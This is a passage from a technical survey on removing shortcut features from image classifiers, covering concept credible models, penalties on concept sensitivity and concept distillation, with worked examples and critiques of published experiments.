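Nobody can test either assumption without knowing $S$. Both also concern the scores a network computes, which may differ from the real properties. If a network has learned to recognize "webbed feet" partly from water, like the entangled concepts Enouen and Galhotra describe, changing the background changes the score and A1 fails.

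A2 can fail just because the scores are noisy. Suppose severity equals the true size of a bone spur, which has variance 1, and the network's score is that size plus noise of variance 0.25. The best prediction of severity from the score alone has a mean squared error of 0.2. If the shortcut matches the true size exactly in training, adding it reduces the error to 0.

A2 also restricts the unknown concepts. If $Y = C + U$, then $U$ is all that remains of $Y$ once $C$ is known, so A2 requires $S$ to be independent of $U$ given $C$. $S$ and $U$ can then be correlated only through $C$, although Wang and colleagues say they assume nothing about the correlation between them.

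### Four models of the same data

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with $Y = C + U$, where $S = C$ in every training row and the model receives all three columns. Let each column have mean 0 and variance 1. Every prediction of the form

$$(1-t)\,C + t\,S + U$$

then fits perfectly. Least squares leaves $t$ open, and the solution with the smallest L2 norm has $t = 0.5$. A bottleneck avoids $S$ but also ignores $U$.

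Their residual method, CCM RES, has two stages. It first trains a bottleneck $f_{\text{CBM}}$ and then, with the bottleneck fixed, trains a second model $f_x$ on the whole input to supply what is missing:

$$f_{\text{RES}}(x) = f_{\text{CBM}}(x) + f_x(x).$$

Their EYE method, CCM EYE, fits the weights of both channels together. It uses the sum given earlier, $\theta_c\cdot f_c(x) + \theta_x\cdot f_x(x)$, in which $f_c$ computes the concepts and $f_x$ is now the last layer of an ordinary network. With the concepts as the listed features, the EYE penalty is

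$$J(\theta_x, \theta_c) = \lVert\theta_x\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2 + \lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}\,.$$

In the example, $\theta_x$ contains the weights on $S$ and $U$. The penalty rises from 2.41 at $t = 0$ to 3.08 at $t = 0.5$ and 4 at $t = 1$, so the EYE method puts no weight on the shortcut.

The table shows what each method learns when $U$ is independent of $C$ and when their correlation is 0.6. The results assume a very weak EYE penalty and, wherever least squares has more than one solution, the solution with the smallest L2 norm. "Error" is the mean squared error after $S$ has become independent noise.

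| Method | Prediction, $U$ independent | Error | Prediction, correlation 0.6 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | $0.5C + 0.5S + U$ | 0.5 | $0.5C + 0.5S + U$ | 0.5 |
| Bottleneck | $C$ | 1 | $1.6C$ | 0.64 |
| Residual method | $C + U$ | 0 | $1.3C - 0.3S + U$ | 0.18 |
| EYE method | $C + U$ | 0 | $C + U$ | 0 |

Because $C$ is correlated with $U$, the bottleneck uses $C$ as a proxy for part of $U$ and gives it too much weight. The second stage of the residual method then has to subtract $0.6C$. Since $C$ and $S$ are identical in training, it subtracts $0.3C$ and $0.3S$, so the final model depends on the shortcut $S$.

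### Choosing the strength of the penalty

As with input-gradient penalties, tuning for the best validation accuracy could favour no penalty at all. Wang and colleagues instead treat accuracy as a limit. They choose the largest penalty strength $\lambda$ whose validation accuracy is not statistically worse than that of a standard model, judged by a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. (A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.)

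The rule doesn't require data in which the shortcut is absent, and it makes the model rely on the known concepts as far as accuracy allows. But if the shortcut improves validation accuracy in a way that nothing else can, the rule keeps it in the model. In the example with noisy bone-spur scores, using the scanner type would measurably improve accuracy on a large enough validation set, so the rule would exclude any penalty strong enough to remove it.

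### The consistency proofs

Wang and colleagues prove that both methods can recover the right weights in a linear model. The outcome is $Y = aC + bU + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise with mean 0. In training, $C$ and $S$ are perfectly correlated. With unlimited data, a consistent method should give $C$ a weight of $a$, $U$ a weight of $b$, and $S$ a weight of 0.

The proof for the residual method also requires $U$ to be independent of $S$:

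1. Since $S$ is perfectly correlated with $C$, $U$ is independent of $C$ too.
2. The bottleneck therefore learns the average outcome for each value of $C$, which is $aC + b\,\mathbb{E}(U)$.
3. What remains is $b\,(U - \mathbb{E}(U)) + \epsilon$, which is independent of $S$.
4. The second model learns the part that depends on $U$, and the sum of the two models is $aC + bU$.

Squared error alone is not enough for the last step. When $S = C$ in training, the second model could give $S$ a weight of 5 and $C$ a weight of −5, and their contributions would cancel. A slight L2 penalty prevents this, as does gradient descent (training by small downhill steps) from weights of zero.

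For the EYE method, $U$ may be correlated with $S$ as long as it is not perfectly correlated with $C$. The columns also have to be standardised:

1. With unlimited data, the rule for $\lambda$ requires the lowest possible error on the training distribution.
2. Many sets of weights achieve that error, because $C$ and $S$ are interchangeable, so a penalty can choose among them without increasing it.
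3. An unlisted column with a perfectly correlated listed twin gets no weight under the EYE penalty, as Wang and colleagues had proved in *Learning Credible Models*. The weight on $S$ is therefore 0.
4. With $S$ gone, only the weights $a$ and $b$ give the lowest error.

The method recovers $a$ and $b$ only as the penalty strength $\lambda$ approaches 0, because any positive $\lambda$ also shrinks the useful weights. In the example with independent $U$ and squared error, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $C$ a weight of 0.96 and $U$ a weight of 0.92, while $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 0.996 and 0.991. More importantly, the weight on $S$ is exactly 0 in both cases.

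Wang and colleagues state that both results also hold for the logistic loss, which is standard for yes-or-no outcomes. This is true for the EYE method, since exchanging $S$ for $C$ leaves the predictions unchanged, but not quite true for the residual method. Suppose the log-odds of the outcome are $C + 3U$ and $U$ is normally distributed. Averaging over the unknown $U$ makes the outcome look less dependent on $C$, so the bottleneck gives $C$ a weight of only about 0.5. The second stage must supply the other 0.5 and can again divide it between $C$ and $S$.

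### What the second channel has to look like

A penalty on $\theta_x$ is useful only if the size of $\theta_x$ reflects how much the model uses the second channel. In the training problem as written, $f_x$ is frozen, so training cannot scale up its outputs to compensate for a smaller $\theta_x$.

Wang and colleagues may not have frozen $f_x$ in their experiments. They describe the training of all their networks together and do not mention freezing $f_x$. They did apply weight decay, which acts as an L2 penalty on a network's weights. If $f_x$ was also being trained, weight decay would have limited the rescaling without making the penalty proportional to reliance.

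The initial scale of $f_x$'s output matters even when $f_x$ is frozen. Suppose $Y = C$ and $S = C$ in training, but the second channel outputs $2S$. Relying on the concept alone gives an EYE penalty of 1. A weight of 0.4 on $C$ and 0.3 on the second channel gives the same predictions with a penalty of only 0.8, so training with EYE favours these weights, and the shortcut supplies 60% of each prediction. Standardising the outputs of both channels before applying the penalty avoids this.

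A frozen channel must also represent the shortcut separately from the unknown concepts. The proofs assume this by giving the model $C$, $S$ and $U$ as separate columns, but a network trained on biased images may compute mixtures of them. Suppose again that $Y = C + U$, with $C$ and $U$ independent, and that the only output of $f_x$ is $U + S$. Since $S = C$ in training, the only weights that fit perfectly are 1 on this output and 0 on $C$. Any penalty weak enough to preserve this fit therefore leaves the model dependent on the shortcut. Once $S$ becomes noise, the mean squared error is 2, twice that of the bottleneck.

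### Birds in noisy photographs

The first experiment used the 200-species bird collection, with the amount of noise in a photograph as the shortcut. Some species are harder to photograph, so their pictures could plausibly be noisier. Wang and colleagues assigned each species one of ten noise levels, so knowing the level would narrow 200 species down to about 20.

To satisfy A1, they trained the concept network on photographs whose noise was unrelated to the species. To satisfy A2, they set the noise level according to the predicted species rather than the true one. A bottleneck trained on clean photographs made this prediction from the concepts, so the noise contained no information beyond them.

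The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals for the clean photographs. "Concepts and image, no penalty" is the EYE method with $\lambda = 0$.

| Model | Noise as in training | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7 | 55.8 (54.7–57.3) |
| Bottleneck | 71.6 | 72.8 (71.7–73.9) |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 (68.6–70.8) |
| Residual method | 75.6 | 76.0 (74.8–77.2) |
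| EYE method | 76.0 | 75.2 (74.1–76.5) |

The standard network lost about 20 points of accuracy when the noise disappeared. Both concept credible models kept nearly all their accuracy and beat the bottleneck model, by 3.2 points for the residual method and 2.4 for EYE. The unknown concepts were therefore useful, though the known ones accounted for most of the accuracy.

Access to the concepts raised clean accuracy from 55.8% to 69.7% without the EYE penalty, and adding the penalty raised it another 5.5 points. The 5.5-point gain is the fairer measure of the penalty's effect, because the concept network had trained without the shortcut, an advantage the standard network lacked.

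The rule for $\lambda$ worked well here. Increasing $\lambda$ up to $10^{-4}$ did not reduce accuracy on the noisy photographs, and each increase improved accuracy on the clean ones. Changing the number of noise levels did not affect the overall result.

Wang and colleagues also drew heat maps with integrated gradients. All the models appeared to concentrate on the bird, including the standard network that relied heavily on noise. The noise covers the whole image, so an expert could not have masked it, and the maps would not have revealed the problem.

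### When the assumptions fail

To violate A1, Wang and colleagues trained the concept network on photographs in which the noise matched the species with some probability. The concept credible models still did better than the others on clean photographs, except when that probability was 1, because the concepts assumed to be safe were then as exposed to the shortcut as everything else.

To break A2, they replaced some of the concept scores with random numbers but kept the noise levels set by the original scores. The noise level then carried information that the remaining concepts lacked. With 100 scores replaced, a linear model given the concepts and the noise level did significantly better than one given only the concepts. Both methods still beat the other models on clean photographs unless every concept was random, in which case they did about as well as the standard network.

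A harder version tied the noise level directly to the true species, so the noise carried information found in neither $C$ nor $U$. EYE still beat the standard network on clean photographs and was about as accurate on noisy ones. The residual method did worse than the standard network on noisy photographs and on some of the clean ones. The penalty helped only against the strongest shortcut, where the noise always followed the species. With weaker shortcuts, the model without a penalty matched EYE.

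These tests show more about how the methods behave in deep networks than the proofs do. But they all use the same kind of shortcut, a noise level, which is easy to distinguish from a bird's shape and colour. A sign of disease may be harder to separate from the mark of a particular scanner.

### Patient sex in chest X-rays

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to detect pulmonary oedema, excess fluid in the lungs, using 107,510 chest X-rays. No one had labelled a set of concepts for this task, so they trained a separate network to recognise an enlarged heart, which is medically related to oedema, and used the 2,048 outputs of its last layer as the concepts $C$.

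These outputs are "known concepts" only in a loose sense, because the expert judged only that the two conditions are related, and nobody named or checked the individual outputs. The approach takes little effort, but a doctor can't object to a weight on output 1,317 the way they could to a weight on asthma.

The shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers removed some of the women with oedema and some of the men without it, which raised the correlation between being male and having oedema to 0.65. In the heart data, the correlation between being male and having an enlarged heart was only −0.025, so sex was of little use to the network trained on them. Its outputs could still contain information about sex, since a network can represent things that barely help with its task.

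They then varied the correlation in the test data from 1 to −1. All the models got much worse as it approached the reverse of the training pattern. Wang and colleagues consider this inevitable, because sex helped predict oedema even when $C$ was known, which violates A2. EYE did better than the other models across the range. It beat the bottleneck by the most when the test data resembled the training data, and the rest by the most when the correlation had reversed.

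With stronger correlations in training (0.7 and above), the bottleneck outperformed EYE on test data that differed greatly from the training data. This is to be expected, because the rule for $\lambda$ keeps more of the shortcut the more the shortcut improves validation accuracy, whereas a bottleneck has no second channel through which to use it. Developers may therefore do better with EYE if they expect a moderate change and with the bottleneck if they expect a drastic one.

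In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues returned to the PhysioNet data on deaths in intensive care, using linear models and the established risk score as $C$. They defined the shortcuts as all unlisted features whose correlation with a listed one exceeded a threshold, and set them to zero in testing. EYE did best when the threshold was high and came second to the bottleneck when it was low. The definition favours EYE, which penalises exactly this kind of feature. Many of the shortcuts were also other summaries of the same lab values, so in a hospital they would be unlikely to stop working while the listed versions still worked.

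The residual method had trouble beating the other models in this experiment. At a threshold of 0.8, 57% of the features in $U$ had a correlation of at least 0.1 with some shortcut, so the method lacked the independence it needs. Wang and colleagues recommend EYE for that reason and because it did better on the clinical data, although the residual method was slightly ahead on the clean bird photographs.

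### Useful evidence that the penalty removes

EYE penalises unknown concepts and shortcuts in the same way, since both are in the second channel. In 2025, Hong and colleagues argued that regularising too strongly against shortcuts can suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

EYE can drop a feature that affects the outcome. Let $Y = C + 0.3U$, with $C$ and $U$ independent, and use squared error. At $\lambda = 0.6$, EYE drops $U$ completely, while $C$ keeps a weight of 0.7. The rule for $\lambda$ should reject such a strong penalty because it makes the predictions worse, but only if the validation set is large enough to detect the difference. In a small hospital study, EYE could drop a real but modest risk factor without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

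Hong and colleagues found that first-layer penalties failed in a small network. A concept credible model is less prone to this failure because it applies the penalty to a final linear step. The rest of the network can still cause problems, as the examples with rescaled and mixed outputs show.

### A shortcut that is cheaper than the truth

The penalty can also prefer a shortcut to the unknown concepts. Suppose there are three independent concepts with variance 1. The expert has listed only $C$, and the outcome is

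$$Y = C + U_1 + U_2 .$$

In training, the shortcut is a standardised summary of the two unlisted concepts:

$$S = \frac{U_1 + U_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

In the arthritis example, this could happen if staff used the mobile scanner mainly for patients with two signs that nobody had put on the list. An honest model uses both signs. It has $\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1 = 2$ and $\lVert\theta_c\rVert_2 = 1$, so its penalty is

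$$2 + \sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.24 .$$

A model that uses the shortcut needs only one weight, $\sqrt{2}$, to reproduce $U_1 + U_2$. Its penalty is

$$\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2 + 1} \approx 3.15 .$$

The table compares four models. The even split has the smallest L2 norm of all perfect fits.

| Model | Weights on $C$, $U_1$, $U_2$, $S$ | EYE penalty | Training error | Error once $S$ is noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
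| Honest | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.71 | 3.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 1, 0, 0, 1.41 | 3.15 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottleneck | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The rule for $\lambda$ would exclude the bottleneck because of its training error. Among the models that fit perfectly, EYE selects the shortcut model, which performs worst in the table when the shortcut fails. This bias grows with the number of unlisted concepts. With nine, the honest model needs unlisted weights that sum to 9, while a standardised summary needs a weight of 3.

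This does not contradict the theorem, because A2 fails. Once $C$ is known, the rest of $Y$ is $U_1 + U_2$, which the shortcut determines exactly. The theorem also requires $S$ to be perfectly correlated with $C$, but here they are uncorrelated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods have no guarantee when $S$ is a function of $U$. But the guarantee covers only shortcuts that duplicate something the expert has already listed, and one cannot tell from the training data whether a real shortcut does.

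Extending the list of concepts can help even if the list remains incomplete. If the expert adds only the concept $U_1$, the honest model's penalty drops to 2.73, while the shortcut model's stays at 3.15. The honest model then has a lower penalty than the shortcut model or any mixture of the two.

EYE can also use a shortcut when both assumptions hold. Suppose the expert has listed two concepts that tend not to occur together, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of −0.5. Let $Y = C_1 + C_2$, and let $S$ equal the same sum in training. The sum also has variance 1, so all the columns are standardised. The concepts alone predict $Y$ perfectly, so $S$ adds no information, and weights of 1 on each concept give a penalty of 1.41. Weights of $\tfrac{2}{3}$ on each concept and $\tfrac{1}{3}$ on $S$ fit equally well with a penalty of 1.33. EYE therefore selects the second set of weights, and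 its mean squared error rises to 0.22 when $S$ becomes noise. The proof does not cover this case because it applies only to a shortcut that duplicates a single concept.

A plain squared penalty on $\theta_x$, which Wang and colleagues mention as an alternative, would do better in both examples. In the first, it would choose the even split, which has an error of 1 instead of 4 once $S$ is noise. In the second, it would put no weight on $S$. Two small examples don't show that it is better in general, but they are a reason to try it alongside EYE.

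### Looking inside the second channel

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents models called CREAM, in which an expert lists the known concepts and also specifies which of them may influence one another and which may influence the label. The network's design blocks unwanted paths between them and can, for example, take into account that two concepts are mutually exclusive. The models also have a regularised second channel beside the known concepts, which is meant to make predictions accurate while the model still relies mainly on the concepts. The expert's restrictions apply to the named concepts, so a shortcut that nobody has named could still enter through the second channel.

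Wang and colleagues likewise say that users of their method still need to examine what the model has learned for $U$, because some shortcuts carry information that the known concepts lack. They suggest that experts interpret and validate the concepts found there. In the dissertation, Wang lists this as future work, along with reducing experts' effort, for example by asking them to name a related task instead of listing relevant features. The chest X-ray study already did that, but its 2,048 unnamed outputs left the experts with even more to interpret.

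## Penalising a network's sensitivity to a concept

A concept credible model needs an expert who can name good concepts, and it adds a second channel to the network. Sometimes the expert instead knows of a bad concept that an existing classifier responds to, such as the coloured patches beside benign skin lesions. Several methods correct such a classifier without changing its architecture. They find a direction in its activations that represents the bad concept, then reduce the effect of that direction on the answer.

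### Concept sensitivity

Cut the network at one internal layer. The first part turns an image $x$ into activations $a(x)$, and the second part, $h$, turns the activations into a class score. Let $v$ be a concept direction of length 1, fitted to examples with and without the concept. The concept sensitivity is

$$S(x) = v\cdot\nabla_a h(a(x)),$$

the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along $v$. A TCAV score records only how often this number is positive. The number itself also shows how strong the effect is.

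Suppose the layer has two units and the score for "benign" is $a_1 + 2a_2$. A coloured patch adds 0.6 to the first unit and 0.8 to the second, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A regular outline, which is a genuine sign of a benign lesion, adds 1 to the first unit only. The sensitivity to the patch is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$, and the sensitivity to the outline is 1.

### Removing the direction from the activations

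Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced two corrections under the name class artifact compensation. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) The first, the projective version, needs no further training. It replaces the activations with

$$a' = a - (v\cdot a)\,v + (v\cdot m)\,v,$$

where $m$ is the average activation of images without the artifact. Every image then has the same position along $v$, and nothing changes at right angles to it.

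In the example, $m = (1, 0)$ represents the activations of a typical benign lesion without a patch. The table shows the "benign" score before and after the correction. The last column is for a different second part, with weights of 1 and −0.75 instead of 1 and 2.

| Image | Activations | Original | Direction removed | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular outline, no patch | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
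| Regular outline, patch | 1.6, 0.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Irregular outline, no patch | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Irregular outline, patch | 0.6, 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to the patch | | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to the outline | | 1 | −0.32 | 1 |

Removing the direction makes the patch irrelevant, as intended, but a regular outline now counts against "benign". The outline and the patch both affect the first unit, so removing one distorts the other. Anders and colleagues state that the method assumes all other concepts lie at right angles to $v$. The new weights avoid the problem by using the second unit to cancel the patch's effect on the first, but finding such weights requires more training.

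Their augmentative version does train the network further. It adds the artifact's direction to the activations of randomly chosen images from every class, so that the artifact no longer predicts the label, and then minimises the ordinary classification loss. The layers up to the chosen one stay fixed.

In both versions, the expert judges what the model has learned. A program called Spectral Relevance Analysis groups the heat maps of one class into clusters, and a person decides which clusters show an artifact. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this revealed watermarks on pictures of cartons, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, and bare upper bodies in pictures of swimming trunks. The clusters also supply the labelled examples for fitting $v$.

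Anders and colleagues tested the augmentative version on handwritten digits, where 20% of one class had a distinctive colour. When every test digit had that colour, accuracy fell to as little as 10% for some networks. After the correction, it was close to the usual 99%. On ImageNet, pasting the artifact into the images themselves clearly helped against a jigsaw pattern but made almost no difference for a watermark on garbage trucks.

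They tested the projective version on skin lesions by adding the patch direction to the activations. At one intermediate layer, this lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and the correction raised it back to 0.96. But the correction removes the same vector that the test adds, so it would do well on this test even if the vector did not represent patches. Heat maps showed that the direction at this layer responded partly to the lesion itself. A direction from a later layer picked out the patches much more precisely.

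### Penalising the gradient along the direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, put the concept sensitivity itself into the training loss. They fine-tune the network on the usual loss plus

$$\lambda\,\bigl(v\cdot\nabla_a h(a(x))\bigr)^2 .$$

In the example, the squared term is $2.2^2 = 4.84$ for the original weights and 0 for the new ones. The layers up to the chosen one again stay fixed, because otherwise training could move the patch to another direction, where the penalty would not apply.

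The expert labels each image as containing the artifact or not, and can also limit the correction to certain classes. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. When they penalised only the timestamp's effect on the "tench" score, the network could still use similar evidence for "digital clock". Both versions of artifact compensation lowered accuracy on classes like "digital clock", because they change the activations for all classes.

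To correct every class, they multiply each class score by a random sign, add up the scores and take the gradient. The gradient of a plain sum could miss a shortcut. If a patch raises one class score by 3 and lowers another by 3, their plain sum does not change, but if the two scores are given opposite signs, the sum changes by 6.

They tested four artifacts. Two of them, the timestamp and shirt collars, appear in one part of the image. Collars rarely appear with blonde hair in the collection of celebrity photographs that contains them. The other two affect the whole image: extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and a message hidden in the lowest-order bits of skin-lesion photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent for VGG-16, one of three network types, first on clean images and then on images with the artifact.

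| Method | Bone age, brightness | Skin lesions, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | Hair colour, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| Projective compensation | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| Augmentative compensation | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
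| Latent gradient penalty | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

The latent gradient penalty had the best or tied-best accuracy on images with the artifact in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. This is better evidence than the skin lesion test by Anders and colleagues, because in three of the datasets the artifact was added to the images rather than the activations, and in the fourth the images already contained it. The input-gradient penalty did not help against extra brightness, because a mask for brightness covers the whole image.

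However, the correction lowered clean accuracy by up to 5.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with the largest drop on skin lesions in another network type (EfficientNet). Training took about 20% longer, compared with 73% longer for the input-gradient penalty. The increase was smaller because the extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer. Like the input-gradient penalty, this one controls the gradient only at the training images, so a larger change along $v$ could still affect the answer.

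### Concept distillation

Both methods fit the concept's direction inside the network being corrected, which may not separate the shortcut from the class. If every zero in the training data is red, the network's direction for "red" may also encode the shape of a zero. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) therefore takes the direction from a teacher, a large network trained on many more images.

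The user supplies a small set of images that show the concept, such as patches of colour, and a set that does not, 50 to 150 images in all. A small encoder learns to translate the teacher's activations for these images into the student's, and a linear classifier then finds $v$ among the translated activations. The student trains on its usual loss plus $\lambda$ times

$$L_C(x) = \bigl|\cos\bigl(\nabla_a L(a(x)),\,v\bigr)\bigr| .$$

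Here $L$ is the ordinary classification loss. The loss $L_C$ is 0 when a small step along $v$ leaves $L$ unchanged and 1 when $v$ is the direction that changes $L$ fastest. Minimising $1 - L_C$ instead would make the network rely more on the concept. The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so a network can't reduce $L_C$ just by becoming less sensitive to everything. In the two-unit example, halving both weights would cut the squared penalty to a quarter but leave the cosine at 0.98.

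Gupta and colleagues found that another choice of $L$ works better. They group each class's activations into $K$ clusters with centres $P_k$ and use

$$L_p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert a(x) - P_k\rVert^2 .$$

The gradient of $L_p$, as written, points from the average of the centres to the image's own activations. The penalty then measures whether images of a class differ along the concept direction, which is not quite the same as whether the network's answer depends on that direction.

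The table shows accuracy in percent on test images of digits, where the shortcut no longer works. The second column gives the best result from three older methods: the input-gradient penalty, expected gradients and contextual decomposition.

| Shortcut | Ordinary | Best older method | Concept loss, no teacher | Concept loss, teacher | Teacher and input-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
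| Colour of the digit | 0.1 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| Grey patch at the edge | 52.8 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Texture of the digit | 11.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 | 48.8 | 56.6 |

The concept loss helps most when the shortcut covers the same pixels as the digit, which makes a mask useless. It has no advantage over a mask in cases where masking works.

The teacher must have learned the concept for the method to help. When Gupta and colleagues trained a small teacher on images of which 5% had the same colour shortcut, the student reached 40.5% accuracy. With the shortcut in 90% of the teacher's images, the student reached only 23.2%, less than the 27.0% it reached without a teacher. A teacher trained only on grey digits gave a similar result, 23.6%.

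They also trained networks to tell women from men in photographs where the women were young and the men old, and tested them on old women and young men. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.0%, a modest gain when guessing scores 50%. The TCAV score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.13. Gupta and colleagues present this as a clear improvement, but Dreyer and colleagues point out that a network insensitive to a concept should score about 0.5. A score of 0.13 means that age now shifts the prediction in the opposite direction on most images, though perhaps only weakly.

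### "Never focus on the colour"

An expert would more naturally state the correction as a rule. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset to show why a mask can't express such a rule. Each computer-generated scene contains several simple objects, and the combination of objects determines its class. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In every training scene of that class the large cube is grey, but in the test scenes its colour is random.

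An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on scenes with the confounding colour but 70.3% accurate on the test scenes. Stammer and colleagues then trained it with masks over the relevant objects, which improved its heat maps but raised test accuracy only to 70.8%. The network already relied on the cube, and no mask can separate the cube's shape from its colour because both occupy the same pixels, as with the coloured digits.

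Their solution changes the architecture. One network turns the scene into a table with a row for each object and columns for its shape, size, material, colour and position. A second network predicts the class from this table. Integrated gradients give each entry an attribution, which can then be penalised. The expert's rule "never focus on the colour" becomes a mask over the colour columns, so the expert can again work with named columns, as with hospital records.

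| Training | Three classes, test | Seven classes, test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network with masks | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Object table | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Object table with rules | 91.3 | 95.0 |

Masks did help in the version with seven classes. The table of objects also helped before anyone gave feedback, perhaps because it made attributes such as material easier to use.

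The rules in the last row were the true definition of each class, which is much more information than a single prohibition. Stammer and colleagues also tried one global rule, that grey should never matter. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the overall figure is an average over the three classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen, on average, from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied a lot between runs, and Stammer and colleagues don't explain the fall, but even a correct rule can evidently have side effects. The first network had also learned to recognise objects from fully labelled scenes of the same kind, and most photographs don't have such labels.

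### Finding the shortcut as a logical rule

These methods require somebody to identify the shortcut first. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extracts logical rules from a trained network for a person to read. A selector sends some images to a small model that predicts from named concepts and expresses each prediction as a rule. The procedure repeats on the remaining images until these small models, which together form a mixture of interpretable experts, cover at least 90% of the images.

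In a classifier that distinguishes water birds from land birds, a rule extracted for a misclassified water bird contained the concept "forest". Ghosh and colleagues then fine-tuned the network with layers that use regression to estimate how much of the activations the unwanted concepts explain, and remove that part. They extracted the rules again to check that the background no longer appeared in them.

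The corrected network was right on 94.4% of its worst group of birds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 90.6% for the best competing method, which needs to know each training image's group. Overall accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.0%. The results for the extracted rules are harder to accept. With the remaining images included, the reported accuracy is 90.2% overall and 92.1% on the worst group, but overall accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy if both refer to the same images.

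The final check is also weaker than it seems, and the improvement on the worst group is better evidence. The rules can include only concepts that a classifier can recover from the network's activations with at least 70% accuracy. After the correction, the background concepts fell below that threshold, so the new rules could not have included them even if the network still used traces of the background.

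### Whether one direction captures the concept

Except for the object tables and the logical rules, these corrections all assume that a single direction represents the concept. Even with good examples, the direction a classifier learns can fail to do so. Suppose a patch raises unit 1 by 1, while brightness varies independently of patches and raises units 1 and 2 by equal amounts. A linear classifier detects patches best by computing $a_1 - a_2$, which cancels the brightness, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But adding a patch to an image moves the activations along $(1, 0)$.

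In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe this problem and propose taking the direction from the pattern of the activations instead. The simplest version is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is $(1, 0)$ in the example. Dreyer and colleagues compared both kinds of direction with the average change in activations when they added an artifact to the images. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity to this change was above 0.9 for the difference in averages and below 0.6 for directions from linear classifiers. The directions closer to this change also led to better corrections.

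Like linear classifiers, though, averages can't separate features that always occur together, such as red beaks and snow when every red-beaked bird stands in snow. Anders and colleagues ran into this problem in ImageNet, where every stole picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. At a late layer, the correction mainly removed the stole.

In a classifier that distinguished men from women, their direction for "shirt collar" also responded to uncovered ears. They had fitted it only to photographs of men, because few women in the collection wore collars, and on women it responded to long hair and a pearl necklace as if they were collars. The correction fixed 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% on women, but spoiled some correct predictions. Because 94% of predictions were already correct, the new errors outnumbered the fixes and overall accuracy fell.

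More recent work tries to separate such directions after fitting them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the directions of different concepts orthogonal, and the new direction for a timestamp located the timestamp more precisely in the images. The method needs labels for the other concepts too, so it can't protect concepts that nobody thought to label.

A concept may also have several directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that almost all the vision models it tested encode "three", but that many learn the same concept separately for each regime, or kind of input. Suppose a patch moves the activations along $(1, 0)$ in close-ups and along $(0, 1)$ in other photographs. A single direction fitted to both kinds of photograph is $(0.71, 0.71)$. Removing it leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$ for a patch in a close-up and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ elsewhere, so later layers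 could still detect the patch. The paper also found that the directions for different regimes are more similar in models whose representations are more linear within each regime.

There is a theoretical reason to expect single directions in some models. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives conditions under which a model that handles new combinations of concepts must represent each image as a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. Projective compensation would be safe in such a model. But a classifier usually needs correcting because its training data lacked some combinations, such as malignant lesions with patches, so it is among the models least likely to represent concepts this way.

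### Useful information lost with the shortcut

Even an accurate direction for the shortcut may overlap with useful evidence, as the patch did with the outline. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls the result "collateral damage". In the comparison by Dreyer and colleagues, projective compensation lowered clean accuracy on hair colour from 93.7% to 56.6% in VGG-16, and on skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7% in EfficientNet.

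*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes applying the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the artifact matters for the prediction. In the two-unit example, correcting only the images with patches would keep the right scores for clean images. But a lesion with both an irregular outline and a patch would still score 1.32 for "benign", higher than a typical benign lesion.

### Changing the images instead

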